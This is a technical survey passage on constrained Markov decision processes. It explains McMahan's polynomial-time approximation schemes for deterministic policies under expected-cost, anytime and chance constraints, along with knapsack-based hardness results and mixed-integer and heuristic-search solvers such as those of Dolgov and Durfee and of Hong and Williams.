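With two states, two actions and five steps, this is already $2^{31}$, or about two billion.

### Dividing a demand is a knapsack problem

Choosing the demands for the next states is hard even if each state has only two options. Suppose the agent can demand either nothing from a state, at no cost, or a fixed amount at a fixed cost. It then has to find the set of states with the lowest total cost whose demands, weighted by the states' probabilities, add up to at least the required total. This is the minimization version of Knapsack, which is NP-hard.

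For example, in the two-step process from the section on deterministic policies, a random first step leads to one of three states, each with probability 1/3. In each state, the agent may take an item.

| State | Reward | Cost | Contribution to expected value | Contribution to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

A demand between 0 and 21 on state 1 costs as much as a demand of 21, so the agent only needs to consider 0 and 21, and likewise for the other states.

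McMahan solves this problem with a second dynamic program, which goes through the next states one at a time. It keeps track of the expected value $u$ secured so far, starting from $u = r_h(s,a)$. With the states numbered from 1 to $S$, and writing $P_t$ for the probability of moving to state $t$, the lowest cost of the remaining assignments is

$$g(t, u) = \min_{v_t} \left[ P_t\, \overline{C}_{h+1}(t, v_t) + g(t+1,\ u + P_t v_t) \right].$$

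After the last state, $g(S+1, u)$ is 0 if $u \ge v$ and infinite otherwise.

The number of different values of $u$ can still double with each state. The algorithm therefore rounds $u$ down to a multiple of $\delta$ after every addition. Because rounding can push an acceptable total below the demand, it also relaxes the final test to $u \ge v - \delta(S+1)$.

Suppose the demand at the first step is 9 and $\delta = 0.3$. The process has four states, including the initial one, so the relaxed test requires a total of $9 - 0.3 \cdot 5 = 7.5$. Using exact costs for the second step, the update compares eight assignments:

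| Demands on states 1, 2 and 3 | Exact value | Rounded totals after each state | Cost | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No |
| 0, 0, 12 | 4 | 0, 0, 3.9 | 2 | No |
| 0, 15, 0 | 5 | 0, 4.8, 4.8 | 3 | No |
| 21, 0, 0 | 7 | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 | 3 | No |
| **0, 15, 12** | **9** | **0, 4.8, 8.7** | **5** | **Yes** |
| **21, 0, 12** | **11** | **6.9, 6.9, 10.8** | **5** | **Yes** |
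| 21, 15, 0 | 12 | 6.9, 11.7, 11.7 | 6 | Yes |
| 21, 15, 12 | 16 | 6.9, 11.7, 15.6 | 8 | Yes |

The lowest accepted cost is 5, which is also the exact answer. Without the relaxed test, the algorithm would have rejected the demands 0, 15 and 12, which earn exactly 9 but have a rounded total of only 8.7.

Rounding saves no work in such a small update. But with 50 next states and two options for each, there would be $2^{50}$ assignments, while the number of multiples of $\delta$ within the possible range of values stays manageable.

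### The additive guarantee

The algorithm also rounds the demands themselves to multiples of $\delta$. At each step, rounding the running total costs at most $S\delta$ of value, and rounding the demands on the next states costs at most another $\delta$ on average. Over $H$ steps this comes to $H(S+1)\delta$, and rounding the initial demand adds one more $\delta$. McMahan therefore sets

$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{H(S+1)+1},$$

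which makes the total loss at most $\epsilon$.

The algorithm returns a deterministic policy that stays within the budget and has value at least $V^* - \epsilon$, or correctly reports that no policy is feasible. The returned policy stays within the budget because the algorithm never rounds costs. Rounding demands down and relaxing the test can only lower the cost of meeting a given demand, so the algorithm never rejects the rounded optimal value for exceeding the budget.

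If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, every value lies between $-Hr_{\max}$ and $Hr_{\max}$. This range contains on the order of $N = H^2 S r_{\max}/\epsilon$ multiples of $\delta$. For every step, state, action and demand, the second dynamic program goes through up to $S$ next states, $N$ running totals and $N$ new demands. The total time is therefore proportional to

$$HS^2A \cdot N^3, \qquad \text{which is} \qquad O\!\left(\frac{H^7 S^5 A\, r_{\max}^3}{\epsilon^3}\right).$$

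A variant in McMahan's appendix starts from the demand $v$ and subtracts what each next state contributes. The final test then compares the remainder with $r_h(s,a)$, which is the same for every demand. One table can therefore serve all the demands at once, which removes a factor of $N$ and reduces the time to

$$O\!\left(\frac{H^5 S^4 A\, r_{\max}^2}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

Both bounds are polynomial but large. For 10 states, 10 steps, 2 actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, they come to $2 \times 10^{15}$ and $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations, leaving out constant factors. McMahan reports no experiments, so the scheme's speed on typical problems is unknown.

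### Relative error and the size of the rewards

For non-negative rewards, a second version guarantees a value of at least $(1-\epsilon)V^*$. It rounds to a grid on which each point is $1/(1-\delta)$ times the one before, using the same $\delta$. Each rounding therefore keeps at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the value. Bernoulli's inequality bounds the combined effect:

$$(1-\delta)^{H(S+1)+1} \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

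The running time is

$$O\!\left(\frac{H^7 S^5 A}{\epsilon^3} \log^3 \frac{r_{\max}}{r_{\min}\, p_{\min}}\right),$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability and $r_{\min}$ the smallest reward. If some rewards are zero, $r_{\min}$ has to mean the smallest positive reward, with zero as a separate grid point, because the bound would otherwise be infinite. The size of the rewards enters only through a logarithm, so this version runs in polynomial time even when they are very large numbers. The appendix variant reduces the exponents here in the same way as for the additive version.

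Both versions need their assumptions about rewards unless P = NP. In a knapsack instance with whole-number values, a policy within $\epsilon = 1/2$ of the optimum is exactly optimal, so a polynomial-time additive approximation for rewards of any size would solve Knapsack in polynomial time. The additive version is therefore an FPTAS only when $r_{\max}$ is at most polynomial in the input length. This assumption is unnecessary if a loss of $\eta\, r_{\max}$ is acceptable for some fraction $\eta$, because setting $\epsilon = \eta\, r_{\max}$ cancels $r_{\max}$ from the running time.

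If rewards could be negative, the relative guarantee would be as hard to achieve as solving Knapsack exactly. Suppose a knapsack instance has whole-number values and a target of $V$, and we add a compulsory first step with a reward of $-(V-1)$. The optimal value $V^*$ is then positive exactly when some set of items reaches the target. An algorithm that guaranteed $(1-\epsilon)V^*$ whenever $V^*$ is positive would return a policy of positive value in exactly those cases, which would solve Knapsack.

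### Which constraints the scheme covers

McMahan's proof applies to any cost measure that he calls time-space recursive. Such a measure has to satisfy two requirements. The cost from any history onward must equal the immediate cost plus a non-decreasing function $f$ of the next states' probabilities and costs:

$$C_h = c_h(s,a) + f\big(\text{the pairs } (P_t, C_{h+1}(t)) \text{ for all next states } t\big), \qquad C_{H+1} = 0.$$

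It must also be possible to compute $f$ one next state at a time, as the second dynamic program does. This means that $f = g(1)$, where

$$g(t) = \alpha\big(\beta(P_t,\, C_{h+1}(t)),\ g(t+1)\big), \qquad g(S+1) = 0.$$

The function $\beta$ combines the probability and cost of one next state, and the non-decreasing function $\alpha$ adds the result to what the later states contribute.

| Constraint | $\beta(p, c)$ | $\alpha(x, y)$ |
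|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost | $pc$ | $x + y$ |
| Almost-sure | $c$ if $p > 0$, otherwise 0 | $\max(x, y)$ |
| Anytime | $c$ if $p > 0$, otherwise 0 | $\max(0, x, y)$ |

The almost-sure row needs a correction when costs can be negative. Because the recursion starts from 0, the maximum can never fall below 0, so the recursion computes the anytime cost instead of the almost-sure cost. For the trip "road, road, station", with costs 3, 3 and −2, the result is 6 instead of 4. The fix is to use $-\infty$ as the starting value and as the value of states that cannot occur.

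Assigning the demands is easy under almost-sure and anytime constraints, because only the next state with the highest cost matters. The agent can set a ceiling on the cost and give each next state the largest demand it can meet under that ceiling. The best assignment uses the lowest ceiling at which the demands reach the required total. The second dynamic program is needed only for expected costs, where the costs of the next states add up.

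If costs are random, the agent assigns a separate demand to each combination of next state and incurred cost. When every cost has at most $m$ possible values, this increases the running time by a factor of $m^3$.

Chance constraints do not fit the definition. The probability of overspending can be computed by averaging the probabilities at the next step, but the recursion would have to end with 1 for runs that exceed the budget and 0 for the others, whereas the definition requires 0 for all runs. In the three-item example, taking item 3 at the last step is harmless if the agent has spent nothing but puts it over budget if it has already spent 3, so the cost of a plan depends on the past.

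Chance constraints are inapproximable in general, but the scheme applies to some of them. McMahan describes them as provably inapproximable, citing Xu and Mannor's result that even finding a feasible policy can be NP-hard. However, if a yes/no flag is enough to record whether a run has failed, the probability of failure becomes an expected cost once the flag is added to the state, and the scheme applies. For small whole-number costs, a counter can replace the flag. McMahan leaves open whether a more general condition than his would also allow efficient approximation.

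### One constraint, and a policy with memory

The scheme handles only one constraint. With two, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no scheme that respects both budgets can exist unless P = NP. McMahan allows several costs if a strict order of priority makes it possible to rank any two combinations of them, but separate budgets do not provide such a ranking.

The agent must also remember its current demand. The example with 10 states and 10 steps has about 22,000 possible demands, and for each combination of step, state and demand, the policy must store an action, plus a demand for each next state.

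Because of this memory, the scheme does not need Khonji's local transitions. When two earlier states require different values from a shared successor, the agent's demand on arrival depends on which state it came from.

The memory also affects which open questions the scheme resolves. McMahan lists three: whether polynomial-time approximation is possible for anytime constraints, for almost-sure constraints, and for deterministic policies under expected-cost constraints.

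For almost-sure and anytime constraints with a single budget, randomizing never helps, so the best deterministic policy with memory is the best policy of any kind. The scheme approximates its value in polynomial time, even though computing that value exactly can be PSPACE-hard.

For expected costs, the claim to have closed a question open since Feinberg's hardness proof holds for deterministic policies with memory, but not for the stationary deterministic policies covered by that proof. In the discounted model, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best stationary deterministic policy within a constant factor unless P = NP. McMahan extends his scheme to this model by cutting the process off once later rewards are negligible, assuming that an action with zero cost is always available from then on. The resulting policies depend on the time and the demand, so they are not stationary.

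The scheme also does not cover deterministic Markov policies, which choose actions based only on the state and the step. In the coin-toss example, the policy worth 9 is not Markov, and the scheme gives no way to find the best Markov policy, worth 7.

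## Overspending slightly: approximation for chance, multiple and mixed constraints

The scheme in the previous section never exceeds the budget, but it handles only one constraint and excludes most chance constraints. In *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan gives an algorithm that handles multiple constraints and chance constraints. Its policies achieve at least the optimal value $V^*$, but may exceed each limit by a chosen $\epsilon$.

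The algorithm can also handle different types of constraint at once. McMahan's example is an autonomous vehicle that must never run out of fuel (an anytime constraint), must limit its average CO2 emissions (an expected-cost constraint) and must keep the risk of excessive wear low (a chance constraint).

### Giving each state a budget for the future

The algorithm adds a budget $b$ to the state. Under an expected-cost limit, an agent in the augmented state $(s, b)$ may incur an expected cost of at most $b$ from then on. It chooses an action $a$ and a budget $b_{s'}$ for every possible next state, subject to

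$$c_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, b_{s'} \;\le\; b.$$

When the process moves to $s'$, the agent continues from $(s', b_{s'})$. After the last step, the remaining budget must be at least 0.

In the coin-toss version of the three-item example, the agent starts with a budget of 4. It can assign 5 to heads and 3 to tails, since they average 4. It then takes items 1 and 3 after heads and only item 1 after tails, for an expected value of 9. The scheme in the previous section finds the same policy by requiring a value of 11 after heads and 7 after tails.

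The demand-based algorithm handles only one constraint because it minimizes the cost of achieving a given value. With two kinds of cost, there may be no single minimum, since one plan may burn less fuel while another causes less wear. The budget algorithm maximizes value within given limits. Value is a single number however many limits there are, so the budget $b$ can be a list with one entry per constraint.

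The disadvantage is that the algorithm has to round budgets instead of demands, which can lead to overspending.

### Which constraints qualify

McMahan requires the cost from each history onward to follow a recursion of the form

$$C_h = c_h(s,a) + \underset{s'}{f}\; g\big(P_h(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, C_{h+1}(s'), \qquad C_{H+1} = 0.$$

The function $g$ turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1, and $f$ combines the weighted costs of the next states.

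| Constraint | Weight $g(p)$ | Combination $f(x, y)$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost | $p$ | $x + y$ | $B$ |
| Almost-sure | 1 if $p > 0$, otherwise 0 | $\max(x, y)$ | $B$ |
| Anytime | 1 if $p > 0$, otherwise 0 | $\max(0, x, y)$ | $B$ |
| Chance | $p$ | $x + y$ | $\delta$ |

For a chance constraint, the state must first include the cost accumulated so far. The agent then incurs a separate cost of 1 at the last step if the accumulated total exceeds $B$.

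The combination must also not magnify errors. If the cost of every next state rises by $x$, the combined cost must rise by at most $x$. Averages and maxima have this property, but an unweighted sum over $S$ next states does not, because it could multiply a rounding error by $S$ at every step.

The almost-sure recursion again needs a correction when costs are negative. One fix is to add a constant $K$ to every cost, large enough that none is negative, and to add $HK$ to the budget. Every run's total cost then rises by the same amount as the budget.

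### Rounding up and relaxing the test

Dividing a budget among the next states is a knapsack problem, just like dividing a demand, and the algorithm again goes through the next states one at a time. It rounds the weighted total $F$ of the budgets assigned so far up to a multiple of a unit $\ell$ after each addition. For an expected-cost limit, the best value obtainable from states $t, \dots, S$ is

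$$G(t, F) = \max_{b_t} \left[ P_t\, \overline{V}_{h+1}(t, b_t) + G\big(t+1,\ \lceil F + P_t b_t \rceil_\ell\big) \right],$$

where $P_t$ is the probability of moving to state $t$ and $\lceil\cdot\rceil_\ell$ denotes rounding up.

To make up for the rounding, the algorithm relaxes the final test, as the demand scheme does. It accepts a division if

$$c_h(s,a) + F \;\le\; b + \ell(S+1).$$

The allowance covers up to $S$ roundings of the running total, plus one rounding of the budgets, which the algorithm also rounds up to multiples of $\ell$.

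In the earlier two-step process, the first step leads to one of three states, each with probability 1/3. The items there have rewards of 21, 15 and 12 and costs of 9, 9 and 6, and the budget is 4. Including the initial state, $S = 4$. If $\ell = 0.2$, every test has an allowance of $0.2 \cdot 5 = 1$, so a budget of 8 is enough for an item that costs 9, and a budget of 5 is enough for the item that costs 6. At the first step, the algorithm accepts rounded totals of up to 5.

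| Budgets for states 1, 2 and 3 | Rounded total | True expected cost | Value | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0, 0, 5 | 1.8 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 0, 8, 0 | 2.8 | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| 8, 0, 0 | 2.8 | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| 0, 8, 5 | 4.6 | 5 | 9 | Yes |
| **8, 0, 5** | **4.6** | **5** | **11** | **Yes** |
| 8, 8, 0 | 5.6 | 6 | 12 | No |
| 8, 8, 5 | 7.4 | 8 | 16 | No |

The algorithm takes items 1 and 3, overspending by 1 to get a value of 11. The best deterministic policy within the original budget is worth 7.

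In general, the relaxed test adds at most $\ell(S+1)$ of overspending at each of the $H$ steps, and rounding the initial budget adds at most $\ell$. McMahan therefore sets

$$\ell = \frac{\epsilon}{1 + (S+1)H},$$

which limits the total excess to $\epsilon$. In the example, $\ell = 0.2$ corresponds to $\epsilon = 2.2$, so the actual excess of 1 is well within the guarantee.

### The guarantee and the running time

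For $m$ constraints, the algorithm either returns a policy with value at least $V^*$ that exceeds each limit by at most $\epsilon$, or correctly reports that no policy meets the original limits. This makes it a $(0, \epsilon)$-additive bicriteria approximation, as defined in the first section. McMahan proves this for deterministic policies with memory, so $V^*$ is the best value among those policies. An extension to randomized policies replaces each maximization with a linear program.

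The running time is

$$O\!\left(\frac{H^{6m+1} S^{4m+2} A\, (c^{\max} - c^{\min})^{3m}}{\epsilon^{3m}}\right),$$

where $c^{\max}$ and $c^{\min}$ are the largest and smallest costs. This is polynomial if $m$ is constant and the costs are at most polynomial in the input length. For 10 states, 10 steps, 2 actions, costs between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations with one constraint. Each further constraint multiplies it by $10^{13}$.

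McMahan's February 2025 preprint describes one experiment, on knapsack problems. The algorithm ran faster than the textbook knapsack FPTAS and stayed within the budget almost every time. The preprint gives no figures, and the published version omits the experiment.

A relative version allows each limit to grow by a fraction $\epsilon$. For a positive budget $B$, it needs $\ell = \epsilon B / (H(S+1)+1)$; McMahan's formula has $B$ in the denominator, which appears to be a slip. With non-negative costs, this version covers all problems with almost-sure or anytime constraints, because no feasible policy can take an action that costs more than the budget. McMahan states that it covers all problems with non-negative costs, but under an expected-cost limit a feasible policy may take an action with a very large cost in a state it rarely reaches, so the proof still needs a bound on the largest cost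 relative to the budget.

### When a small excess changes the answer

An earlier section used the three items to build a problem with two expected-cost limits and no feasible deterministic policy. Taking an item incurs its usual cost, with a budget of 4, and skipping it incurs a second cost equal to its value, with a budget of 8.

| Items taken | First cost | Second cost | Within 4 and 8? | Within 5 and 9? |
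|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | No | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 7 | No | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | 5 | No | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 4 | No | No |

With $\epsilon = 1$, the algorithm may return any of the first three policies even though the original problem is infeasible. A returned policy therefore does not prove that the original limits can be met, but a report of "infeasible" is reliable. With $\epsilon = 1/2$, the algorithm must report infeasibility, because all the costs are whole numbers and every policy exceeds some limit by at least 1.

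### Two relaxations in one chance constraint

For a chance constraint, McMahan's guarantee is

$$\Pr\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h > B + \epsilon\right] \le \delta + \epsilon.$$

The policy may overspend with a slightly higher probability than the original constraint allows, and a run counts as overspending only if its cost exceeds $B$ by more than $\epsilon$. The algorithm rounds accumulated costs to keep the number of augmented states polynomial, which relaxes the budget. It then rounds the permitted probability when dividing it among the next states, which relaxes the probability limit.

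The first $\epsilon$ is an amount of cost and the second is a probability, so the meaning of the guarantee depends on the units of cost. Suppose we measure the three items' costs in tens, so they are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, with $B = 0.4$, $\delta = 0.25$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. Items 1 and 3 together cost 0.5, so they fit the relaxed budget. The best values for an agent that may randomize are as follows.

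| Budget | Permitted probability of overspending | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 9.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 10.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 12.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 12.75 |

In the original units, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 does not change which items fit the budget. An $\epsilon$ of 1 would let items 1 and 3 fit, but it would also raise the permitted probability above 1, so the constraint would exclude nothing.

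When $\delta$ is small, adding $\epsilon$ to it can loosen the constraint considerably. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the policy may overspend in 11% of runs instead of 1%. The proof does not require the budget and the probability to have the same tolerance, so the two can be chosen separately, but smaller tolerances take more time. The number of augmented states, which replaces $S$ in the running time, is on the order of $SH^2(c^{\max} - c^{\min})/\epsilon$. The 10-state example then has about 10,000 augmented states, and the bound rises to $2 \times 10^{34}$ operations.

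An agent that must meet the original constraint can run the algorithm with the stricter limits $B - \epsilon$ and $\delta - \epsilon$. This guarantees that the policy meets the original constraint, but its value may fall below $V^*$. In the example, the stricter limits are 0.3 and 0.15, and the best value within them is 8.35 instead of 9.25. Lu and Yi also round in the safe direction, taking the initial budget down and each cost up. They note that a policy whose total cost is often just below the budget may then fail the rounded test even though it meets the original constraint.

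### Why "provably inapproximable" and "approximable" are both right

McMahan's 2024 claim that chance constraints are provably inapproximable applies to algorithms that must satisfy the constraint exactly. His 2025 algorithm may return a policy that slightly violates it.

The corrected knapsack reduction for chance constraints shows how much difference this makes. For weights of 3, 3 and 2 and a weight limit of 4, it allows the agent to incur a penalty with probability at most 0.0625. An agent that takes all three items incurs a penalty with probability 0.12, which breaks the original constraint. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the permitted probability rises to 0.1625, so the agent can take all three.

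The same thing happens with larger weights. If the weights add up to a million, an agent that takes every item incurs the penalty with probability at most one in a million. To distinguish sets that fit the knapsack from sets that are one unit too heavy, $\epsilon$ would have to be around $10^{-12}$. The running time is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, so it would be exponential in the number of digits in the weights. The reduction therefore proves that exact feasibility is hard, but it doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm for a fixed tolerance.

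### Randomized policies have a simpler solution

If the agent may randomize, rounding costs and solving a linear program gives a stronger guarantee. The method combines results from earlier sections and does not come from McMahan's paper.

The agent adds its rounded total cost to the state, as in the rounded algorithm for anytime constraints, with a unit of $\epsilon/H$. Any policy that meets the original chance constraint therefore also keeps the recorded total within $B$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. A linear program finds the best policy with this property, which is worth at least $V^*$ and satisfies

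$$\Pr\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h > B + \epsilon\right] \le \delta.$$

This approximation relaxes the budget but not the probability. In the 10-state example, the program has about 200,000 variables, which is far more manageable than $2 \times 10^{34}$ operations.

The same program handles McMahan's vehicle with one counter for fuel and one for wear, and it deletes every action that would take the recorded fuel total over the budget. The limit on average emissions adds one row and no counter, so it holds exactly. The number of counters must stay constant, but the number of expected-cost limits can grow with the input.

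McMahan's algorithm is therefore most useful for deterministic policies, which a linear program does not generally find. Another option for a single chance constraint is to round the costs, add the recorded total to the state, and apply the demand scheme from the previous section. This keeps $\delta$ exact for deterministic policies too, but the value may fall short of $V^*$ by a chosen amount.

### Anytime limits that charge a run more than once

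McMahan's anytime chance constraint limits the probability of being over budget at each step separately. To express this as a single recursive cost, he charges the agent 1 at every step where its accumulated cost exceeds $B$. The expected total charge is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \Pr[\,C_t > B\,],$$

where $C_t$ is the cost accumulated by step $t$. This is the expected number of steps spent over budget, not the probability of overspending. The published version uses the same formula.

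Limiting this sum to $\delta$ is sufficient but often much too strict. In the original three-item example, with $B = 4$ and $\delta = 0.25$, an agent that takes everything is over budget after steps 2 and 3, so the sum counts each such run twice. The agent can therefore take everything in only 1/8 of runs, for a value of 8.125. The correct optimum is 9.25, because no cost is negative and the anytime constraint is therefore equivalent to the ordinary one. Over a longer horizon $H$, a run that overspends at the first step and stays over budget is counted $H$ times.

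The resulting policies still meet the anytime constraint up to the tolerance, but the algorithm no longer guarantees that they achieve a value of $V^*$. It may also report that a feasible problem is infeasible.

If the aim is to limit the probability of ever overspending, a yes/no flag like the one for bad states can ensure that each run incurs the charge at most once.

A separate limit for each step requires $H$ constraints. McMahan encodes the anytime expected-cost constraint this way, but his algorithm runs in polynomial time only when the number of constraints is constant. With 10 steps, the exponent of $H$ would be 61. The theorem therefore does not prove his claim that anytime expected-cost constraints can be handled in polynomial time under deterministic policies. If the agent may randomize, the linear program from the section on expected costs solves the problem with these constraints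 exactly.

### How far the lower bounds match

McMahan describes his guarantee as optimal unless P = NP, because matching lower bounds show that its main restrictions are necessary. Earlier sections covered two of these restrictions. The guarantee has to allow some overspending, because finding a deterministic policy within two budgets is NP-hard, and it has to assume some bound on the costs, as McMahan and Zhu showed.

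The third restriction is that the number of constraints must be constant. McMahan proves that finding a policy within any fixed $\epsilon$ of feasible is NP-hard if the number of constraints grows like some fixed root of the input size, such as its square root. He reduces from the Hamiltonian path problem, the problem of deciding whether a route through a graph can visit every node exactly once.

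Each of the $n$ nodes becomes a state with its own kind of cost. Each visit to the node adds 1 unit of that cost, and the budget for each cost is 1. An agent that makes $n$ visits without repeating a node follows a Hamiltonian path. Allowing an excess of 1/2 changes nothing, because the number of visits is a whole number. Multiplying the costs and budgets by a constant greater than $\epsilon$ extends the argument to larger $\epsilon$.

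This result cannot cover randomized policies under expected-cost limits, because linear programming solves that case in polynomial time. For example, suppose the starting node leads to either of two pairs of nodes, and the nodes in each pair lead only to each other. No Hamiltonian path exists, but an agent that picks a pair with a fair coin and then spends four steps alternating between its two nodes visits each of the five nodes exactly once on average.

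The upper and lower bounds also leave a gap. If the number of constraints grows with the logarithm of the input size $n$, McMahan's algorithm takes time of roughly $n^{\log n}$, which is more than polynomial but much less than exponential. The lower bound does not rule out a faster algorithm in that case, or show that the large exponents in the running time are necessary.

### Continuous states

McMahan extends the algorithm to processes whose state is a number in an interval, such as a vehicle's position on a road. Rewards, costs and transition probabilities must be Lipschitz in the state, meaning that they change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the state. The algorithm rounds each state up to a point on a grid and solves the resulting finite problem.

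If $\lambda$ is the sum of the three Lipschitz constants, $L$ the length of the interval and $K$ the largest reward or cost, the grid has on the order of

$$\frac{\lambda H K L^2}{\epsilon}$$

points. Rounding the state changes the rewards as well as the costs, so the guarantee weakens from $(0, \epsilon)$ to $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$: the policy may fall short of the optimal value by $\epsilon$ and exceed each limit by $\epsilon$. For $\lambda = 3$, $H = 10$, $K = L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 300 grid points.

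McMahan states this result for expected-cost, almost-sure and anytime constraints, but not for chance constraints. The indicator in a chance constraint jumps from 0 to 1 when the accumulated cost exceeds $B$, so it is not Lipschitz.

The argument for almost-sure and anytime constraints appears to need a further assumption. Suppose an action is safe at a grid point but has a tiny probability of causing a costly accident at the true state nearby. The transition probabilities can still be Lipschitz, because the probability of an accident may fall gradually to zero as the state approaches the grid point. The algorithm calculates zero risk and may choose the action, but the accident can then occur in the real process and exceed the budget by far more than $\epsilon$. McMahan's bound includes the smallest positive transition probability in the rounded process, which doesn't help because the accident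 has probability zero there. Requiring nearby states to have the same possible next states would exclude this example. Under an expected-cost limit, such an accident does little harm because it is too unlikely to add much to the average.

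## Solvers and conservative substitutes used in practice

The approximation schemes in the previous sections run in polynomial time, but their bounds are often too large to be useful even for small problems. Some practical planners instead solve the NP-hard problem exactly and rely on typical instances being easier than the worst ones. Others replace the constraint with a stricter one that is easier to check but yields a lower reward.

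### An integer program for stationary deterministic policies

In the discounted model, the linear program for expected-cost limits may split a state's occupancy between several actions. To prevent this, Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, turn it into a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program keeps the occupancy variables $q(s,a)$, the flow equations and the budget rows, and adds a variable $z(s,a)$ for each state and action:

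$$q(s,a) \le M\, z(s,a), \qquad \sum_a z(s,a) \le 1, \qquad z(s,a) \in \{0,1\}.$$

If $z(s,a) = 0$, the agent cannot take action $a$ in state $s$. At most one action per state has $z(s,a) = 1$, so the policy is deterministic. The constant $M$ must be at least as large as the optimal policy's largest occupancy. In the discounted model, the occupancies sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $M = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is always large enough.

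Dolgov and Durfee also allow rewards and costs to have different discount factors. They knew of no earlier computationally feasible algorithm for this case. A policy has a different occupancy measure for each discount factor, but a single set of $z$ variables can link all these measures.

Solvers handle such programs by branch and bound. In the three-item example with $B = 4$, the solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and gets the linear program's solution, worth 9, which takes half of item 3. It then considers two smaller problems, one without item 3 and one with it. Each has a fractional solution worth $8\tfrac{2}{3}$, so the solver splits both again:

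| Fixed choices | Best fractional value |
|---|---|
| Skip 3, skip 2 | 7 (item 1 alone) |
| Skip 3, take 2 | $7\tfrac{1}{3}$ |
| Take 3, skip 1 | $7\tfrac{1}{3}$ |
| Take 3, take 1 | Over budget |

Every policy here has a whole-number value, so neither branch with an upper bound of $7\tfrac{1}{3}$ can contain a policy with a value above 7, and the search ends. In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially.

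The same approach works for other objectives. Savas and colleagues use an extended version to find a stationary deterministic policy that maximizes the probability of reaching a target while keeping its discounted cost below a threshold. They prove that deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-complete.

### Choosing the constant when nothing is discounted

Schmalz and Trevizan's *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* adapts the program to problems with no discounting or fixed horizon, where a run ends when the agent reaches a goal. The agent minimizes one expected cost subject to limits on others.

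Here $M$ is harder to choose. Dolgov and Durfee's method finds it by maximizing the total occupancy with a linear program, but that total may be unbounded if the agent can circle between two states without reaching the goal. Schmalz and Trevizan prove that $M = p^{-n}$ is always large enough for deterministic policies that reach the goal, where $p$ is the smallest positive transition probability and $n$ is the number of non-goal states. A value this large is necessary for some processes. For example, if every step succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise sends the agent back to the start, the agent visits the start $p^{-n}$ times on average.

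With $p = 1/2$ and 20 states, the bound is already about a million. A constant that large causes numerical errors. If a solver treats $z = 0.00001$ as zero and $M$ is a million, an action that should be forbidden can still have an occupancy of 10. If $M$ is too small, the program may exclude the best policy or make a feasible problem appear infeasible.

One remedy is to start with a small $M$ and multiply it by a fixed factor until the program finds a feasible policy. The cost $U$ of that policy is an upper bound on the optimal cost. If every action costs at least $g$, the optimal policy takes at most $U/g$ actions on average, so solving once more with an $M$ of at least $U/g$ gives the optimum. This procedure never stops if the problem is infeasible. Alternatively, one can drop $M$ and the $z$ variables and directly require that at most one $q(s,a)$ in each state be positive, since commercial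 solvers support this kind of constraint.

### Searching with prices

The integer program needs variables for every state, including states that no sensible policy would visit. Heuristic search starts from the initial state and adds others only when a good policy might visit them. It uses optimistic estimates of the remaining cost, so it can safely ignore a state if even the estimated cost is too high.

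Hong and Williams (2023), in *An anytime algorithm for constrained stochastic shortest path problems with deterministic policies*, combine this kind of search with the Lagrange multipliers from the section on expected costs. "Anytime" in their title means that one can stop the algorithm early and use the best policy found so far. It does not refer to anytime constraints, since the limits in their problem apply to expected costs.

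The algorithm first searches for the Lagrange multipliers that give the tightest bound on the optimal value. It solves an unconstrained problem for each set of multipliers it tries and keeps the best feasible policy it finds. If that policy's value does not match the bound, the algorithm fixes the multipliers and lists policies from best to worst by Lagrangian value. It stops when no remaining policy can beat the best feasible one found.

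The three-item example shows how slow this listing can be. The best price is 2, which gives an upper bound of 9, while the best feasible policy takes item 1 alone and has a value of 7. At that price, two of the eight deterministic choices have a bound of 9, four have a bound of 8 and two have a bound of 7. The gap between 9 and 7 makes the prices a poor guide even in this tiny problem, and the algorithm has to go through six choices before the seventh proves that nothing beats item 1.

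With several limits, the first stage may not find a feasible policy at all. Schmalz and Trevizan give the example of an agent that has to travel from A to B with at most 5 units of fuel and 5 of time:

| Speed | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

A randomizing agent goes slowly with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4, which costs 2.6 on average and meets both limits. A deterministic agent has to travel at medium speed, which costs 7. Medium speed has the lowest total cost under some penalties, such as 5.75 per unit of fuel and 10 per unit of time. If medium speed took 5 units of time instead of 4, it would still meet both limits, but choosing slow or fast with equal probability would cost 3, use 5 units of fuel and take 4.5 units of time. This mixture would beat medium speed under any penalties, so either slow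 or fast would always have a lower total cost than medium. Schmalz and Trevizan call problems of this kind "interesting". They cannot occur with a single limit, because a high enough penalty always leads to a feasible policy if one exists.

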